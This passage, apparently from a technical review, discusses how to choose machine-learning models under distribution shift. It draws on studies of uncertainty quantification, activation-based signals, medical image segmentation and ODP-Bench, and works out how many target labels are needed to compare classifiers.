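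The type of shift matters more than the choice between these rules. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) used seven engineering datasets to tune eight methods that predict a range instead of a single number. They scored each method by the width of its ranges plus a penalty for missing the true value. They asked whether larger gains from tuning on source data went with larger gains at test.

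| Test data | Rank correlation of the improvements | Tuned version better than default |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 0.33 | 59% |
| Mild shift, inputs overlapping the source | 0.40 | 58% |
| Severe shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Source scores were as informative under mild shift as under no shift, but almost useless under severe shift. In five of the seven severe shifts, every target input lay outside the source range on a key variable, such as a ship's speed. In the other two, the relation between inputs and label changed. Tuning still had large effects in some cases. Changing a Gaussian process's kernel improved one method's score by 60 per cent on a building-energy dataset and worsened it by 419 per cent on ship-turbine data. Neither result could be predicted from the source data, which contained no examples from the target region.

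### Signals from the trained network

If validation data are unreliable, an evaluator might instead use a property of the network itself, such as flatness, since networks in flat regions of the loss often generalise well. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested measures of flatness and a measure that takes less computation, based on the average size of a network's activations. They trained 48 small networks at a time on problems from chemistry and biology.

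When the test molecules had different chemical structures from the training molecules, errors rose, but the rank correlation between validation loss and test loss was still moderate to strong. The correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.77 across all the molecular tasks, including those without a shift. It was 0.19 for predicting how cells respond to unseen drugs, and about zero on two protein tasks (0.01 and −0.10).

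The activation measure predicted the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training loss, on the molecular tasks, but it didn't select better networks where validation failed. Test loss is training loss plus the gap, so a network with a smaller gap can still have a higher test loss. For example, a network with a training loss of 0.4 and a gap of 0.3 has a test loss of 0.7, while one with a training loss of 0.1 and a gap of 0.5 has a test loss of 0.6.

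On one protein task, selecting networks by the activation measure gave lower squared error than selecting them by validation in all 20 repetitions, but most of the networks selected by activation had collapsed. In the median selected network, 99.8 per cent of the units were inactive and the output was nearly constant. After the shift, predicting the training average was close to the best that any candidate could do, so extreme bias gave a low error, but a constant prediction is useless for finding the best protein.

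The other protein task needed the opposite change. Every protein in the target was fitter than the fittest one in training, so the networks had to extrapolate to higher fitness. The best network for the target was four times as wide as the one selected by validation, was less regularised, and used about twice the learning rate. Nagarsekar and colleagues found that adding the activation measure to the validation score made selection significantly worse on this task.

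### Choosing between types of model

Medical image segmentation, in which a model outlines a tumour or other lesion, has an example of models on different lines. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained U-Nets, the standard networks for this task, from scratch. They compared them with DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million ordinary photographs, which they adapted by training different parts of it. The table gives results for breast ultrasound on validation images from the training hospital's collection and on two test sets from other institutions. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 1.

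| Model | Validation | BrEaST (OOD) | BUS-UCLM (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual U-Net, from scratch | 0.824 | 0.646 | 0.598 |
| Plain U-Net, from scratch | 0.818 | 0.655 | 0.632 |
| DINOv2, small added matrices trained (LoRA) | 0.803 | 0.713 | 0.705 |
| DINOv2, only bias terms trained | 0.785 | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 0.649 | 0.610 | 0.666 |

The first four models rank in one order on the validation images and in exactly the reverse order on each test set. Among the versions of DINOv2, Kutlusan and Li used validation to select the LoRA version. The version with only the bias terms trained (the constants that the network adds inside its layers) scored 0.020 and 0.040 higher on the two test sets. Using validation to choose among all the models would have lowered the test scores far more, because it would have selected the residual U-Net, which scored 0.088 and 0.147 below the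 version with only bias terms trained.

The frozen network had by far the lowest validation score and also did worst on BrEaST, so a very low validation score still indicated poor performance there. The comparison is limited because it used only 54 validation images and most models were trained only once. Repeating one run on polyp images changed its score by up to 0.013. Only the version with trained bias terms had its learning rate tuned separately for ultrasound, which may have favoured it. But the gap between the U-Nets and the adapted networks also appeared beyond breast images. The plain U-Net and the LoRA version were nearly equal when averaged over the in-domain polyp images, while the LoRA version scored higher than both U-Nets on all eight OOD test sets in the study.

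### What unlabelled target data add

An evaluator with unlabelled target inputs can reweight the validation examples, as in importance-weighted cross-validation, or estimate target accuracy from the models' own outputs. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of the second kind on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual accuracies, and counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

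The table includes two of the better methods, the confidence threshold of Garg and colleagues and a method based on agreement between models. The second relies on the assumption that models that agree more often on the target are also more accurate there.

| Dataset and source of shift | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, corrupted images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
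| NICO++, backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2, new collection | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| DomainNet, artistic style | 0.84 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Terra Incognita, camera location | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA, one rare group of faces | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |

The methods worked best on artificial corruptions, the type of shift researchers had tested them on most often. They also did well on NICO++, where the shift is large but mostly a covariate shift. On CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the target group is blond men. Because most blond people in the training data are women, networks learn to associate blond hair with women. They then misclassify blond men with high confidence, so methods based on confidence miss the errors. The methods did not fail this way when Yu and colleagues tested subgroups without a misleading correlation.

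These results fit the theoretical limit that unlabelled inputs do not reveal changes in how labels relate to inputs. The table does not show which method to trust on a new dataset, because the two methods' results differ greatly on DomainNet and Camelyon17. In-distribution accuracy was not one of the ten methods, so the benchmark does not measure how much unlabelled data improve on that baseline.

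Under any shift, unlabelled target data can limit how much the choice between two classifiers matters, because their accuracies can differ by at most the share of cases on which their predictions differ. If two candidates disagree on 3 per cent of the target inputs, choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy on those inputs by at most 3 percentage points, whatever the true labels are. The choice may matter a great deal if they disagree on 40 per cent, and labels are then worth paying for.

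Target inputs can also show that validation scores have little bearing on the target. In Lawal and colleagues' study, one method used importance weights and gave no answer where too few source examples resembled the target. It gave no answer for 98 per cent of cases on the five datasets with inputs outside the source range. On the two datasets where the relation had changed but the inputs overlapped, the figures were 37 and 68 per cent.

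### What a few target labels add

As in linear regression, the number of target labels needed to choose between two classifiers depends on how much they differ. Suppose that their accuracies differ by $\Delta$, and that exactly one of them is right on a share $q$ of the target cases. With $n$ randomly chosen labelled cases, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

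On Camelyon17, models with the same ID accuracy had OOD accuracies as far apart as 95 and 50 per cent. If the better model is right wherever the worse one is, $q$ and $\Delta$ are both 0.45. With 25 labels, the standard error is then 0.10, and the measured difference would usually be several times that. Differences like those in Zaveri's study are much harder to detect. If $\Delta$ is 0.01 and $q$ is 0.05, it takes about 2,000 labels for the difference to be twice its standard error.

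A small labelled sample can therefore prevent a very bad choice, but it is too small to tune a regularisation penalty precisely. It is also unreliable for comparing dozens of similar models, because the one with the highest measured accuracy will often be first by luck. Using the labels only on a short list reduces this problem, but a list of the models with the highest ID scores could leave out the best one. In the breast ultrasound study, the two U-Nets had the highest validation scores. A better way to make the list is to remove only the models with clearly poor ID scores, then choose ones that differ in pretraining or regularisation and make different predictions on the target inputs.
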